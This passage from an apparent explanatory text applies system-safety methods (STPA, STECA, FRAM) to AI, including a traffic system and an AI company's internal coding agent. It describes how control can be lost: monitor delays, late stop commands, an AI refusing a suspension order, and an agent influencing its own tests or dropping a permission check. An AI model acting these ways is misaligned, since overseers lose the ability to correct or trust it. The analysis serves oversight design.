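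STPA deliberately does not produce probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by the likelihood and severity of failures. The STPA Handbook argues that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the detailed design exists, and that people are bad at estimating rare events. It reports that real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when they had plausible causes. STPA analysts therefore assume the worst case. For example, they could not delete U-1 from the table on the grounds that most vehicles have emergency brakes.

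This protects against wishful thinking but makes it harder to set priorities. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but the manufacturer's update and the delayed police report both lead to deaths. A road authority that could fix only one of them this year would need figures from trials or traffic records on how often convoys meet fog, how often updates change how vehicles behave, and how late police reports usually are.

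## Adapting STPA to AI systems

The motorway example assumed that an analyst could list MILTON's commands and work out what it had registered about the road. That assumption is reasonable for software whose programmers wrote every rule. But most modern AI systems get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data, and their developers often cannot predict what the resulting system will do.

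In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued for applying systems safety to AI, which requires analysts to study the people and organisations around an AI system as well as the trained model within it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a detailed guideline for doing this with STPA, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

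### What a learned controller changes

An AI system can be a controller and a controlled process at once. MILTON, for example, directs vehicles and takes instructions from staff. STPA can already represent this, as it does for a flight crew that takes instructions from air traffic control and gives commands to an autopilot. But law and training keep the flight crew's place in this hierarchy fairly stable. An AI system can gain control without anyone deciding it should if its users get into the habit of following its advice.

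Its process model is also hard to inspect. Engineers could trace the Mars Polar Lander's early engine shutdown to particular instructions in its software. A large neural network, which underlies most current AI, stores what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, and no single number represents "the spacecraft has landed". An analyst can still specify which errors in the process model would be dangerous, but has to infer from tests whether the system is likely to make them.

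Open-ended outputs make unsafe control actions harder to identify. An insulin pump can get the amount or timing of a dose wrong, and an analyst can work through both. A text-to-image model can produce almost any image, so nobody can examine every output to determine when it would be dangerous. Developers may also discover some of the model's abilities only after release.

Finally, an update can change a system's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. A new instruction that fixes one problem may alter how the system handles unrelated cases, so an analysis done before the update may no longer be correct.

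Rismani and colleagues stress that these difficulties vary by type of AI, and they chose their case studies to show this.

### Three systems and nine control structures

| | Sepsis alarm | Insulin dosing | Storyboard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn doctors in a Dutch hospital that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous response to infection | Set insulin doses for people with diabetes, in a Canadian research project | Help a film-maker show ideas to a client |
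| Type of AI | Linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward | A text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written prompts |
| Human role in use | A doctor decides how to respond | The patient does not choose the dose | An artist writes prompts and selects images |
| Main sources | A published paper and conversations with the developers | Regular meetings with two researchers over several months | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |
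| Unsafe control actions found | 9 in data preparation, 12 in model development, 12 in clinical use | 17 in the dosing loop, with no totals for design or patient care | 22 in data preparation, 16 in assembling the product, 9 in use |

Neither medical system was treating patients. The sepsis alarm ran in the background for research, and the insulin program was still in development.

The researchers kept the four steps of STPA but changed what analysts consider at each one. In the first step, they added losses that engineers rarely list. Artists feared a loss of creativity, and patients valued their independence as well as their health. Writing the losses down lets other people see what is missing and object, though the list may still be incomplete.

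They drew three system boundaries for each case. Each was drawn around the work of building and using the AI, because developers can choose the data and the tests but have little control over what the model learns from them. For the image generator, they found the boundary "use of the demo" too vague to show who could prevent a hazard, so they narrowed it to an artist making a video for a client. Within that boundary, the artist can change the prompt or decide not to publish, and filters can block an image.

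The guideline's most useful idea came from the second step, in which the researchers drew two control structures for the sepsis alarm, keeping its formula the same and changing only the hospital's policy. In one, doctors may ignore the alarm, so it counts as feedback and the doctor is at the top. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to use the alarm, which then constrains what they do, so the AI sits above them.

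The two diagrams lead to different safeguards. A false alarm is a misleading report if the doctor is free to dismiss it, but it is closer to a wrong order if the doctor must act on it, and a baby may be given unnecessary antibiotics. In that case, the hospital would need to say who may overrule the alarm and how quickly. In a third arrangement, which is probably common in practice, the policy lets doctors ignore the alarm, but a doctor who did so and was wrong would have to explain why. An analyst would have to watch the ward or interview its staff to find out which diagram is accurate.

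In the third step, the researchers changed little about the four types of unsafe control action, though timing problems were often missed deadlines between teams rather than late signals. In the fourth step, they found familiar causes, such as missing feedback and wrong beliefs, and added a category for abilities that change after release.

They overstate when they call this last category unique to AI. Leveson's concept of asynchronous evolution already covers cases such as the altered catalyst at Moerdijk. But the plant's engineers could in principle have tested the new catalyst for the known danger, whereas developers may not know which of a model's many behaviours to retest after an update.

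### Hazards from the data to the bedside

The sepsis analysis exposed a problem long before the alarm could reach a ward. Hospital records may contain signs that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test. A model trained on them could score well on past cases by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but be of little use before a doctor suspects sepsis. Testing the finished model on similar records would not reveal this, so the people who prepare the data need to ask doctors why each entry is there.

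In clinical use, doctors who get too many false alarms could start to ignore the true ones. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable even if a baby was harmed because a doctor trusted or misread an alarm.

For the image generator, many of the unsafe control actions came from two teams that depended on each other. A "responsible AI" team set the requirements for filtering training data and pictures, and a product team built the service. If the responsible AI team had too many reviews, its requirements would arrive late, and the product team might launch with filters from an earlier project. The product team might also withhold details of the intended users until it was too late to adapt the filters. Better filter software would not solve either problem, but a rule that no launch date is final until the requirements have arrived might,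 although managers would have to accept the delay.

The insulin analysis shows how much STPA's results depend on the hazards named in the first step. The researchers listed loss of independence and quality of life among the losses, but the only hazards they named for the dosing loop were too large a dose and too small a dose. All 17 unsafe control actions therefore concerned wrong doses, and the researchers reported no social or ethical risks in that loop. Their own diagram shows that the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the dosing program, and a hazard such as "the patient cannot correct a dose" would have led them to examine this.

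Some entries also depart from the STPA Handbook. "The physician misunderstands the output" is a cause, whereas the Handbook defines a hazard as a state of the whole system. The insulin study treats a glucose monitor as a controller whose command is to measure, although a measurement is feedback. Beginners are likely to confuse commands with feedback too, since the mistake appears even in a guideline.

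One researcher led all three analyses and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. The image study took 10 to 12 hours for each of its three parts, time that many companies could spare. The results show that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI and that it directs attention to data preparation and teamwork. The published cases do not report whether any developer changed a design as a result. None of them involved an AI agent, though Simon Mylius analysed a coding agent with STPA in 2025.

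### Loss of control as a broken safety constraint

Writers on AI safety use "loss of control" for anything from a sudden escape by a powerful AI to a slow decline in human influence. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, uses the term only for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adopt a broader definition from STAMP, in which people have lost control when a system they are supposed to keep within its safety constraints operates outside those constraints.

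By this definition, people can lose control of a system for ten minutes and then regain it. If MILTON sends convoys too fast through fog and staff slow them down before anyone is hurt, that still counts as a loss of control. This broad definition is practical because a company can look for causes today without settling whether AI will ever take over. But the term doesn't indicate how serious an event is, so anyone counting these events would need to record their severity and duration separately.

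The researchers studied one simple control loop, in which human controllers supervise a system that contains an AI, send it commands through one channel and receive feedback through another. They then looked for ways the AI's characteristics could weaken each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the controllers decide | Their rules are missing, outdated or too slow, or they do not apply them | A company recognises that it should take an AI system offline, but depends on the revenue |
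| What the controllers believe | They misjudge the AI's goals, abilities or likely response to new conditions | Staff underestimate the AI and keep safeguards that suit a weaker one |
| The process that contains the AI | It does not carry out commands as its designers intended | An AI that pursues only some of the system's goals ignores commands that serve the others |
| The channels for commands and feedback | Messages are wrong, missing or late | A slow connection delays an emergency shutdown |

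One scenario that Barrett and colleagues list as a pathway to loss of control does not fit the definition well. An AI understands the system better than its controllers do, recognises that a command would break a safety constraint, and does not carry it out. The system stays within its limits, so by the definition control has not been lost. For MILTON, this would mean refusing a suspension until the convoys had spread out, which could save lives. Staff would see only the refusal and could not quickly tell whether MILTON had a good reason for it. If designers want such a delay, they should build it into the vehicles as a published rule, so that staff can predict it and nobody has to rely on MILTON's judgement.

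Conversely, an AI may follow commands only because it would have acted that way anyway, a possibility the researchers include in their table of causes. Months of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that the controls worked. Staff could learn more from planned trials in which they command MILTON to do something harmless that it would not have chosen to do, though a system that passed these trials might still disobey when more was at stake.

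To demonstrate the method, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the agent's results with threats they learn about from other sources. In one scenario, the controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from the samples and adjust the agent wrongly. In another, they add a keyword, which makes the agent worse at detecting everything else.

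Controllers might misjudge the agent even if their arithmetic is correct. Suppose the agent reads a million conversations, leaves nearly all of them unflagged and misses five real plots. Controllers who check 1,000 unflagged conversations at random have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding any of the five, so their feedback would almost always show no missed plots. They could learn more by adding realistic test conversations to the stream and counting how many the agent flagged.

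The example lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded place. It does not count the arrest of an innocent person or the surveillance of private messages as losses, although the controllers are supposed to keep false alarms within limits. An analyst who started from PHASE's wider list of losses would probably have included both, and would then have had to weigh them against each increase in the agent's sensitivity.

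Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI controllers, and the regulators and managers above the human controllers. They also warn that controls can decay before anything goes wrong, as when a government relaxes a rule because several years have passed without an accident. They recommend regular audits and formal checks on every change, which could reveal the decay in time to act.

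### Can people control something more capable than themselves?

Most of the diagrams in these studies put people at or near the top, but the insulin-dosing loop has only automated controllers above the patient. If an AI is faster and more capable than the people above it in a diagram, they may have very little control over it.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby made this worry precise in 1956 with his law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states that something can take. The law concerns a controller that has to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. Suppose that each disturbance leads to a different outcome if the controller's response stays the same. Then, with D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. For example, if there are 12 possible disturbances, a controller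 with three responses will be left with at least four outcomes, and it needs 12 responses to hold the outcome to one.

If MILTON can produce millions of different traffic plans and its staff can only approve, reject or suspend, the law seems to make their task hopeless.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give requisite variety a central place in their account of what being in control requires. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly within reach and to achieve them reliably. It has four requirements:

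- being able to set goals and to change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting
- enough variety to deal with whatever the surroundings produce
- subsystems whose goals fit well enough with those of the whole

They distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice, and count only the second towards control. They also include speed, because a heating system that measures the temperature once a year will fail however powerful its boiler is. Speed matters in MILTON's control room too. A person who needs two minutes to judge a traffic plan can judge 240 in an eight-hour shift. At 10,000 plans a shift, the road authority would need 42 people doing nothing else, and they would still have to notice when several individually acceptable plans were dangerous together.

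Barrett and colleagues offer a partial answer from business. A chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people who together know and can do far more than any one person, so a controller need not be more capable than what it controls. But employees work at human speed, want different things, and can report each other to a manager or the police. Many copies of one AI model might share the same faults and act much faster. The researchers acknowledge that people and AI differ in speed and in the scale of deception they are capable of, and call control of a superintelligent AI a different challenge.

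### Limits on access, authority and speed

A better reply is that the D/R limit in Ashby's law applies only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. With a barrier, different disturbances can lead to the same outcome. For example, if every vehicle rejects any instruction to drive less than 60 metres behind another at motorway speed, all of MILTON's plans for closer convoys have the same result, and nobody has to predict which plan it will choose.

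Chin and colleagues describe how a delivery company similarly sets constraints and offers incentives for its drivers, but leaves individual driving decisions to them. A shepherd can also control a flock without controlling each sheep.

For an AI system, such limits can apply to access, authority or speed. A road authority could give MILTON access to signals and speed signs but not to social media accounts or insurers' systems. It could let MILTON retime signals on its own but require a person to approve any road closure. It could also delay non-urgent changes by an hour so that staff have time to object. None of these rules requires anyone to understand how MILTON reached a decision.

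They do require the authority to anticipate which harms to prevent, although it no longer has to predict MILTON's choices. The number of harms depends on what MILTON can affect. A team of traffic engineers might identify most of them for a system that can change only signals and signs, but would miss many for one that can also write software, spend money and negotiate with companies. Limits on access therefore matter most, because they reduce the number of harms the authority must anticipate when setting every other limit.

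Limits on single commands can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over several commands. MILTON might divert traffic from five blocked roads, each time within its authority, and fill every street around a hospital. A limit on total traffic near the hospital would prevent this, but an analyst would first have to think of the hospital. Listing blocked emergency routes as a hazard, as in the motorway example, would prompt the analyst to do so.

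MILTON's authority is harder to limit than its access, because staff may approve nearly every road closure it recommends. The road authority could monitor how often staff disagree with MILTON and how long they spend on each decision. It could also sometimes ask them to judge a case before they see MILTON's recommendation.

Limiting how quickly MILTON can act can itself be dangerous. A new signal pattern can safely wait an hour, but in fog MILTON may have to slow vehicles within seconds. According to Chin and colleagues, rules that constrain a subsystem usually also reduce its ability to deal with the unexpected. Designers could exempt emergencies, but they would need a definition of an emergency that doesn't depend only on MILTON's own report of the conditions. A separate fog sensor could trigger the exemption.

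All these limits depend on the authority being able to manage without MILTON, or at least with less of it. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, with a fallback in case an organisation has to withdraw it. They cite the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna slowed its hiring, then found that service had suffered and began recruiting people again. A company can recover from that within months. A road authority that had lost its traffic engineers might have to keep MILTON running through a crisis because it had nobody left who could set the signals.

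Skills can fade even if the staff remain. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Chin and colleagues describe, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who never had the assistant. Traffic engineers have far more experience of their work than the participants had with the assistant, so the size of the effect may differ for them. Regular shifts without MILTON would show whether the engineers could still do the work, and would help them stay in practice.

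The reply to Ashby's law is therefore strongest for an AI with a narrow job, few connections and limits that other equipment enforces. It is much weaker for a general-purpose system that many organisations depend on, and nobody has tested it on an AI that exceeds human ability in every relevant respect. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AGI. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one could still show designers that they should not build the system. This would require analysts to demand evidence for each control action, because they can draw an arrow from "staff" to "AI" even if the AI would not obey.

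## Three methods applied to a coding agent inside an AI company

Nobody can test whether staff could stop MILTON, but for AI agents that companies already use, outsiders can at least compare a control structure with what the companies publish. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent, which writes and runs software. The paper examines how a company that develops the most capable AI models could lose control of such an agent while using it on the company's own code. The stakes are high because the agent may be able to change the company's infrastructure, perhaps including the systems that train and test AI models.

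The analysis combined STPA with two other safety engineering methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is used to check a written plan for gaps, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to study how normal variation in linked activities adds up.

### A typical company, assembled from public documents

The company in the study is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues built from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and European law. They assumed that it already has safeguards. People normally review the agent's code before it is added to the shared codebase. Automated monitors examine the agent's sessions and pass a few cases to staff. At least some agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Carlucci and colleagues examined whether serious risks remain with these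 safeguards in place.

The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. An earlier definition, from Barrett and colleagues, counted any period in which a system operates outside its safety constraints. Because the newer definition depends on what people are able to do, a company could lose control without noticing if every change its agent made happened to be harmless. Ordinary bugs and security lapses count only if they contribute to loss of control.

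The six losses are those that the company's own managers would find unacceptable:

- loss of intellectual property
- breach of the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- damage to its reputation
- loss of revenue or shareholder value
- loss of legal compliance
- loss of human control over its infrastructure or code

The analysis concentrates on the first and last. The list omits deaths and other harm to the public because the researchers treat society as a separate, higher-level system, and argue that mixing the two would make the results too vague to act on. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a company that used the list to set priorities would judge the theft of an AI model by its own losses, even if the thieves could do far more damage to others.

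Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities because there is no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature. They also rejected fault trees, which assume a clear triggering event that a gradual loss of control may not have.

### STECA: reading a plan for duties that nobody holds

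Engineers make many of their most important safety decisions before they have a detailed design. At that stage they may have only a "concept of operations", a document that describes in ordinary language who will do what. The MIT thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced STECA, a method for analysing such a document, and applied it to a plan for future air traffic in the United States.

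The analyst decides whether each passage describes a controller, a command, a controlled process or feedback, then assembles the pieces into a control structure. The analyst then looks for three kinds of gap: a safety duty that has no owner or conflicts with another goal, a control loop that lacks a part, and two controllers that could give conflicting commands.

*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives an example of each kind of conflict. The air traffic plan it examines made controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each aircraft on its agreed path. A controller who sent a stray aircraft back to its path could put it in the way of another. The plan also let controllers and airline dispatchers negotiate the path of the same flight, so a crew could receive two different instructions.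 Fleming and Leveson proposed that dispatchers stop negotiating over active flights. An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan had listed "human error" as a cause, which gave the designers nothing specific to change.

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their composite company. In a first pass, they used only the companies' publications and laws in force, and marked each part of each control loop as stated, implied or absent. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one supported, contradicted or unknown. They report no totals for these judgments, so their main STECA findings come from the first pass.

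The control structure has fifteen controllers:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 5 | Monitors of the agent's sessions, an AI code reviewer |
| Infrastructure | 4 | The sandbox, access controls for sensitive resources |
| People | 6 | Code reviewers, incident responders, an executive responsible for safety |

These controllers and some unnamed ones appear in 21 control relationships, in which the researchers found about 50 gaps. The documents describe day-to-day enforcement in some detail, and the gaps there mostly concern whether it is sufficient. For instance, a team that examines tens of cases a week may not keep up as the agent's output grows. The documents contain much less about who sets the rules. Four duties have no named owner:

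- deciding what the AI may access, and revising that as its work changes
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of AI, and writing the summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a weaker but more trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

A related problem is that the documents do not identify who writes the policies that four safeguards enforce: the access controls, the list of commands that the agent may run without approval, the automated security tests and the sandbox. Code reviewers see one change at a time. Staff could grant 40 exceptions in a year that are each reasonable, and nobody has the job of checking whether they are still reasonable together.

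The documents do not identify who would pause a model already in use if the company lost confidence in it, which matters because staff in the middle of an incident need to know whom to call. Carlucci and colleagues also report a broader gap. They found that the executive responsible for safety may authorise temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but found nobody with the authority to narrow a model's use or withdraw it. Their own table of control relationships weakens this claim, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

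The researchers acknowledge that a duty may have an owner whom the documents do not name. The composite also probably makes the published record look better than any one company's. A duty counts as having no owner only if none of the sources names one, so a company that publishes less than its rivals would have additional gaps.

Some of the documents have changed too. The study used version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic has since stated more clearly that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but not who would order a pause outside working hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause activity after a serious alert. Anyone repeating the analysis should also include the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, which the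 study does not cite.

### STPA: a stop command that comes too late

For the STPA part, the researchers reduced the fifteen controllers to three: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The process they control is the company's codebase. The study lists eight hazards:

- **H-1:** The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- **H-2:** The company integrates the agent's work without an effective independent check.
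- **H-3:** Automated systems alone filter the monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- **H-4:** The safeguards do not match the agent's abilities or autonomy.
- **H-5:** The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for.
- **H-6:** The agent works faster than staff can detect a problem and intervene.
- **H-7:** The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
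- **H-8:** The company cannot safely shut the agent down or undo its work, because other systems depend on it.

Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands, such as changing the agent's permissions or stopping it. Their main example is a stop command that the safety team gives after the agent has produced something harmful. This could happen because the team recognises the danger at once but has to follow an approval procedure that takes too long, or because a warning is still waiting in a queue.

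Their sources suggest that a flagged case reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into an hour-long session, the reviewer sees it about 80 minutes later. If a colleague has approved the change by then and automated systems have put it into use, stopping the agent no longer helps, and staff have to find everything that depends on the change. As in the motorway example, no part has failed. Barrett and colleagues had already warned that mistimed commands would be especially hard to prevent where an AI acts faster than the people supervising it.

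The researchers' constraint for H-6 requires that staff can detect and stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. If they cannot, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its work until staff catch up. Such delays are easier for code than for traffic, because most code changes can wait an hour. OpenAI's August procedure aims for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light and gives its teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent might therefore run for an hour before anyone had to pause it.

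Stopping the agent can also cause harm. In one of the study's scenarios, a command stops the agent after it has deleted something, such as an old database, but before it has finished building the replacement. In another, the safety team stops an agent that was working properly, and engineers take the next warning less seriously.

The STPA tables connect the late stop to H-1, H-2 and H-4 but not to H-6, the hazard that describes it best, so an engineer who traced the codes from H-6 would not find it. They also omit the command to approve a code change, although approval lets the agent's work into the codebase and the paper's glossary uses it as an example of a command. None of the 22 entries concerns a command that lasts too long or ends too soon, even though the safety team can substitute a trusted model's output for the agent's and could return to the agent too early. The researchers present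 these results as only part of what a full analysis would produce.

A language model wrote most of the raw material for the fourth step. It generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked. A second copy of the model grouped them into the 35 types in the paper.

### FRAM: how normal work produces abnormal results

STPA analysts look for unsafe commands, while FRAM analysts assume that everyone is doing their job in the usual way and ask how the result could still be bad. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the idea that success and failure have the same source. People never have quite enough time or information, so they adjust what they do, and the adjustment nearly always works. But sometimes several small adjustments coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel compares this to resonance in physics, where small, repeated pushes can make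 a structure swing violently.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Describe the activities, which Hollnagel calls functions, and how they depend on each other.
2. Judge how the output of each one could vary.
3. Look for combinations in which variation in one activity amplifies variation in another.
4. Recommend ways to monitor the variation and to reduce it where it does harm.

Each activity has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its timing. Activities are linked when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. Hollnagel's training example is a pot of instant noodles, whose instructions begin with opening the lid and pouring in boiling water. An analyst soon notices that somebody has to boil the water first.

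Outputs can vary in timing, from too early to never, and in precision. An output is "acceptable" if the next person can use it with some adjustment. Slightly cool water is acceptable if the cook lets the noodles stand longer, and a short wait is acceptable if the water was boiling. Cool water and a short wait together produce hard noodles, though neither would have seemed wrong alone.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled four main activities. A developer sets the agent a task, the agent writes code, the company checks and integrates the code, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. Two background activities provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. Most of the variation combines at the check before integration. A reviewer has the developer's endorsement, the agent's code with its explanation, the company's review rules and, in principle, a risk score from the monitors. But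 the monitors work after a session ends, so their score may arrive after the reviewer has decided.

### Four patterns of weakening safeguards

In the first pattern, all the safeguards loosen together. The company's policies determine what the agent may do, how carefully people review its code and when a monitor raises an alert. Over several months, staff may grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and fatigue with false alarms. Rasmussen described layers of protection decaying together in much the same way.

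Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss one harmful change in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check loosens until it misses two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. If the three also come to miss the same changes, 200 in 1,000 get through. A company that tested each check separately would see its error rate double and might not realise that the overall risk had risen 200-fold. The rise might also go unnoticed because, according to the STECA results, the documents assign nobody to keep the underlying policies up to date.

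A model upgrade can suddenly create a similar mismatch. The alert thresholds and the reviewers' expectations fit the old model, while the new one has different abilities and makes different mistakes. This mismatch is most likely if the company lets staff use a new model before testing is finished, which the executive responsible for safety may authorise. Leveson calls such a mismatch asynchronous evolution, and the vehicle update in the motorway example is another case. An upgrade is easier to manage than slow drift because it happens on a known date. The study's constraint for H-4 would require the company to limit the new model to work that the existing safeguards can cover until those safeguards have been improved.

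The third pattern develops through the codebase. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its earlier work influences its later work. It also writes tests and documentation, which people and automated checks use to decide whether new code is normal. Suppose the agent wrongly decides that a permission check is redundant. It leaves the check out and writes tests that pass without it. A year later, a reviewer compares a new change with the surrounding code and finds them consistent, because the agent wrote both. The company has lost an independent standard for judging the agent. It could keep one by having people write and maintain some of the most important tests, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

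In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation of its code influences the reviewer. The explanation arrives with the code, so the reviewer learns what the change is supposed to do and then tends to confirm that it does so. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. That is plausible, but they have not measured it, and explanations also help reviewers notice when code does something other than its stated purpose. A company could find out which effect is stronger by planting known faults in a set of changes and showing half the reviewers the explanation before the code and the other half after it.

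The sources of variation that meet at the integration check are less independent than Carlucci and colleagues say, as their first and fourth patterns show. One set of policies affects every source, and the developer's endorsement may rest on the same explanation that the reviewer reads.

### Work as described and work as done

FRAM analysts are supposed to watch or interview people to learn how they really work. Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, which describe how a company intends people to work. For example, a developer's policy may require a person to approve each unusual command without showing how often that person reads the command before approving it. The four patterns therefore follow from how the activities are linked, and nobody has yet checked whether they occur or how strongly.

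FRAM also needed a change, because Hollnagel starts from the assumption that technology varies little, while people vary often and widely. A coding agent varies as people do, but at machine speed and without a colleague's concern for reputation. The researchers therefore treated the agent as highly variable and suggested that FRAM may need a new category for AI.

Another limit, which is harder to remove, is the assumption that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. This excludes an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so a company should take them seriously even if it trusts its AI completely. But fixing all four would not show that the company was safe from an AI with hostile aims.

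The researchers discarded two other patterns. The first, in which information leaks as a side effect of normal work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The second, in which the safeguards' own software deteriorates, was an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting both was useful because it shows that the procedure did not turn every worry into a finding.

They did not rank what remained because that would require data on incidents, monitoring volume and reviewer workload, which companies do not publish. They present the results as candidates for a company to check against its own systems, and acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards.

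The researchers used language models in all three methods, including to suggest possible FRAM patterns, and warn that this may have affected which scenarios they considered. They also worry that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI whose code it reviews. The same concern applies to an AI that suggests how an AI could go wrong. People who run software systems could test this by writing their own scenarios before they see the model's list.

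Carlucci and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is almost certainly right, since such tests include no reviewers, approval procedures or unowned policies. But the researchers did not compare their results with an ordinary audit of the company's software practices. A good auditor might also have found the missing owners and accumulated exceptions. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the weakness of testing only the model than for the advantage of these three methods over other ways to examine an organisation.

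### Summary figures for the public and full data for an auditor

The three methods lead to two kinds of request for information. A company could answer most of the STECA and STPA questions with a better description of who is responsible for what. The FRAM patterns concern change over time, so a single description cannot settle them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report figures such as these:

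- the share of agent activity that monitors cover
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the number of AI-written changes compared with the capacity of human reviewers
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions or sandbox rules

Publishing some of this in detail would help an attacker. The researchers therefore propose giving the public aggregated or redacted indicators and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

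Anthropic has tried something similar with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Under later terms, described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also received extensive other private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the missing material. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers have also received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems.

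These reviews show that a company can share much more with an outsider than with the public. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish the same operating figures at regular intervals so that readers can see trends, which these reviews do not yet provide. Anthropic's April 2026 policy change allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's own governance, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. An auditor appointed by a regulator would have less reason to worry about losing access after a critical report.

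The company's choice of which figures to publish also matters. Suppose it handles 99 alerts in five minutes each and one in ten hours. The average is about 11 minutes, which looks excellent, but in the ten-hour case a stop command would have come too late. A public report could include the longest delay without revealing its cause, and the auditor could then examine that alert.

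## Turning findings into safeguards and safety arguments

A hazard analysis lists things that could go wrong. Somebody then has to decide what to change, who will be responsible for the change and how to find out whether it works.

### From a finding to a requirement that someone can test

Some of the remedies Stanton and Harvey proposed for the Hawk exercise only restated the risk. The same could easily happen with the finding that MILTON's plans do not reach the staff who supervise it. For example, the remedy "MILTON must send its plans to staff" gives an engineer little to build. An analyst can do better by first naming the hazard that the missing message could lead to, which is that MILTON changes the road network before staff can object. The analyst can then use STPA to derive a requirement from that hazard. The answers below are invented.

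| Step | Question | Answer for MILTON |
|---|---|---|
| Invert the hazard | What must always be true? | No non-urgent road closure takes effect until staff have had ten minutes to reject it |
| Assign the constraint | Who or what can enforce it? | The computer that runs the roadside signs, which refuses any closure that the control room has not released |
| Specify the feedback | How would anyone know that it holds? | The control room logs when each plan appears on screen, and the signs log when each closure takes effect |
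| Choose a test | What would show that it fails? | Engineers request closures without a release and count any that take effect |

Assigning the constraint is the step most likely to go wrong. If the road authority assigns it to MILTON, the safeguard depends on the system it is supposed to limit. Assigning it to the staff gives them a duty but no means of holding a closure back. The sign computer can hold a closure back, but someone at the authority must also be responsible for the rules the computer follows, so that they don't end up like the AI company policies for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no author.

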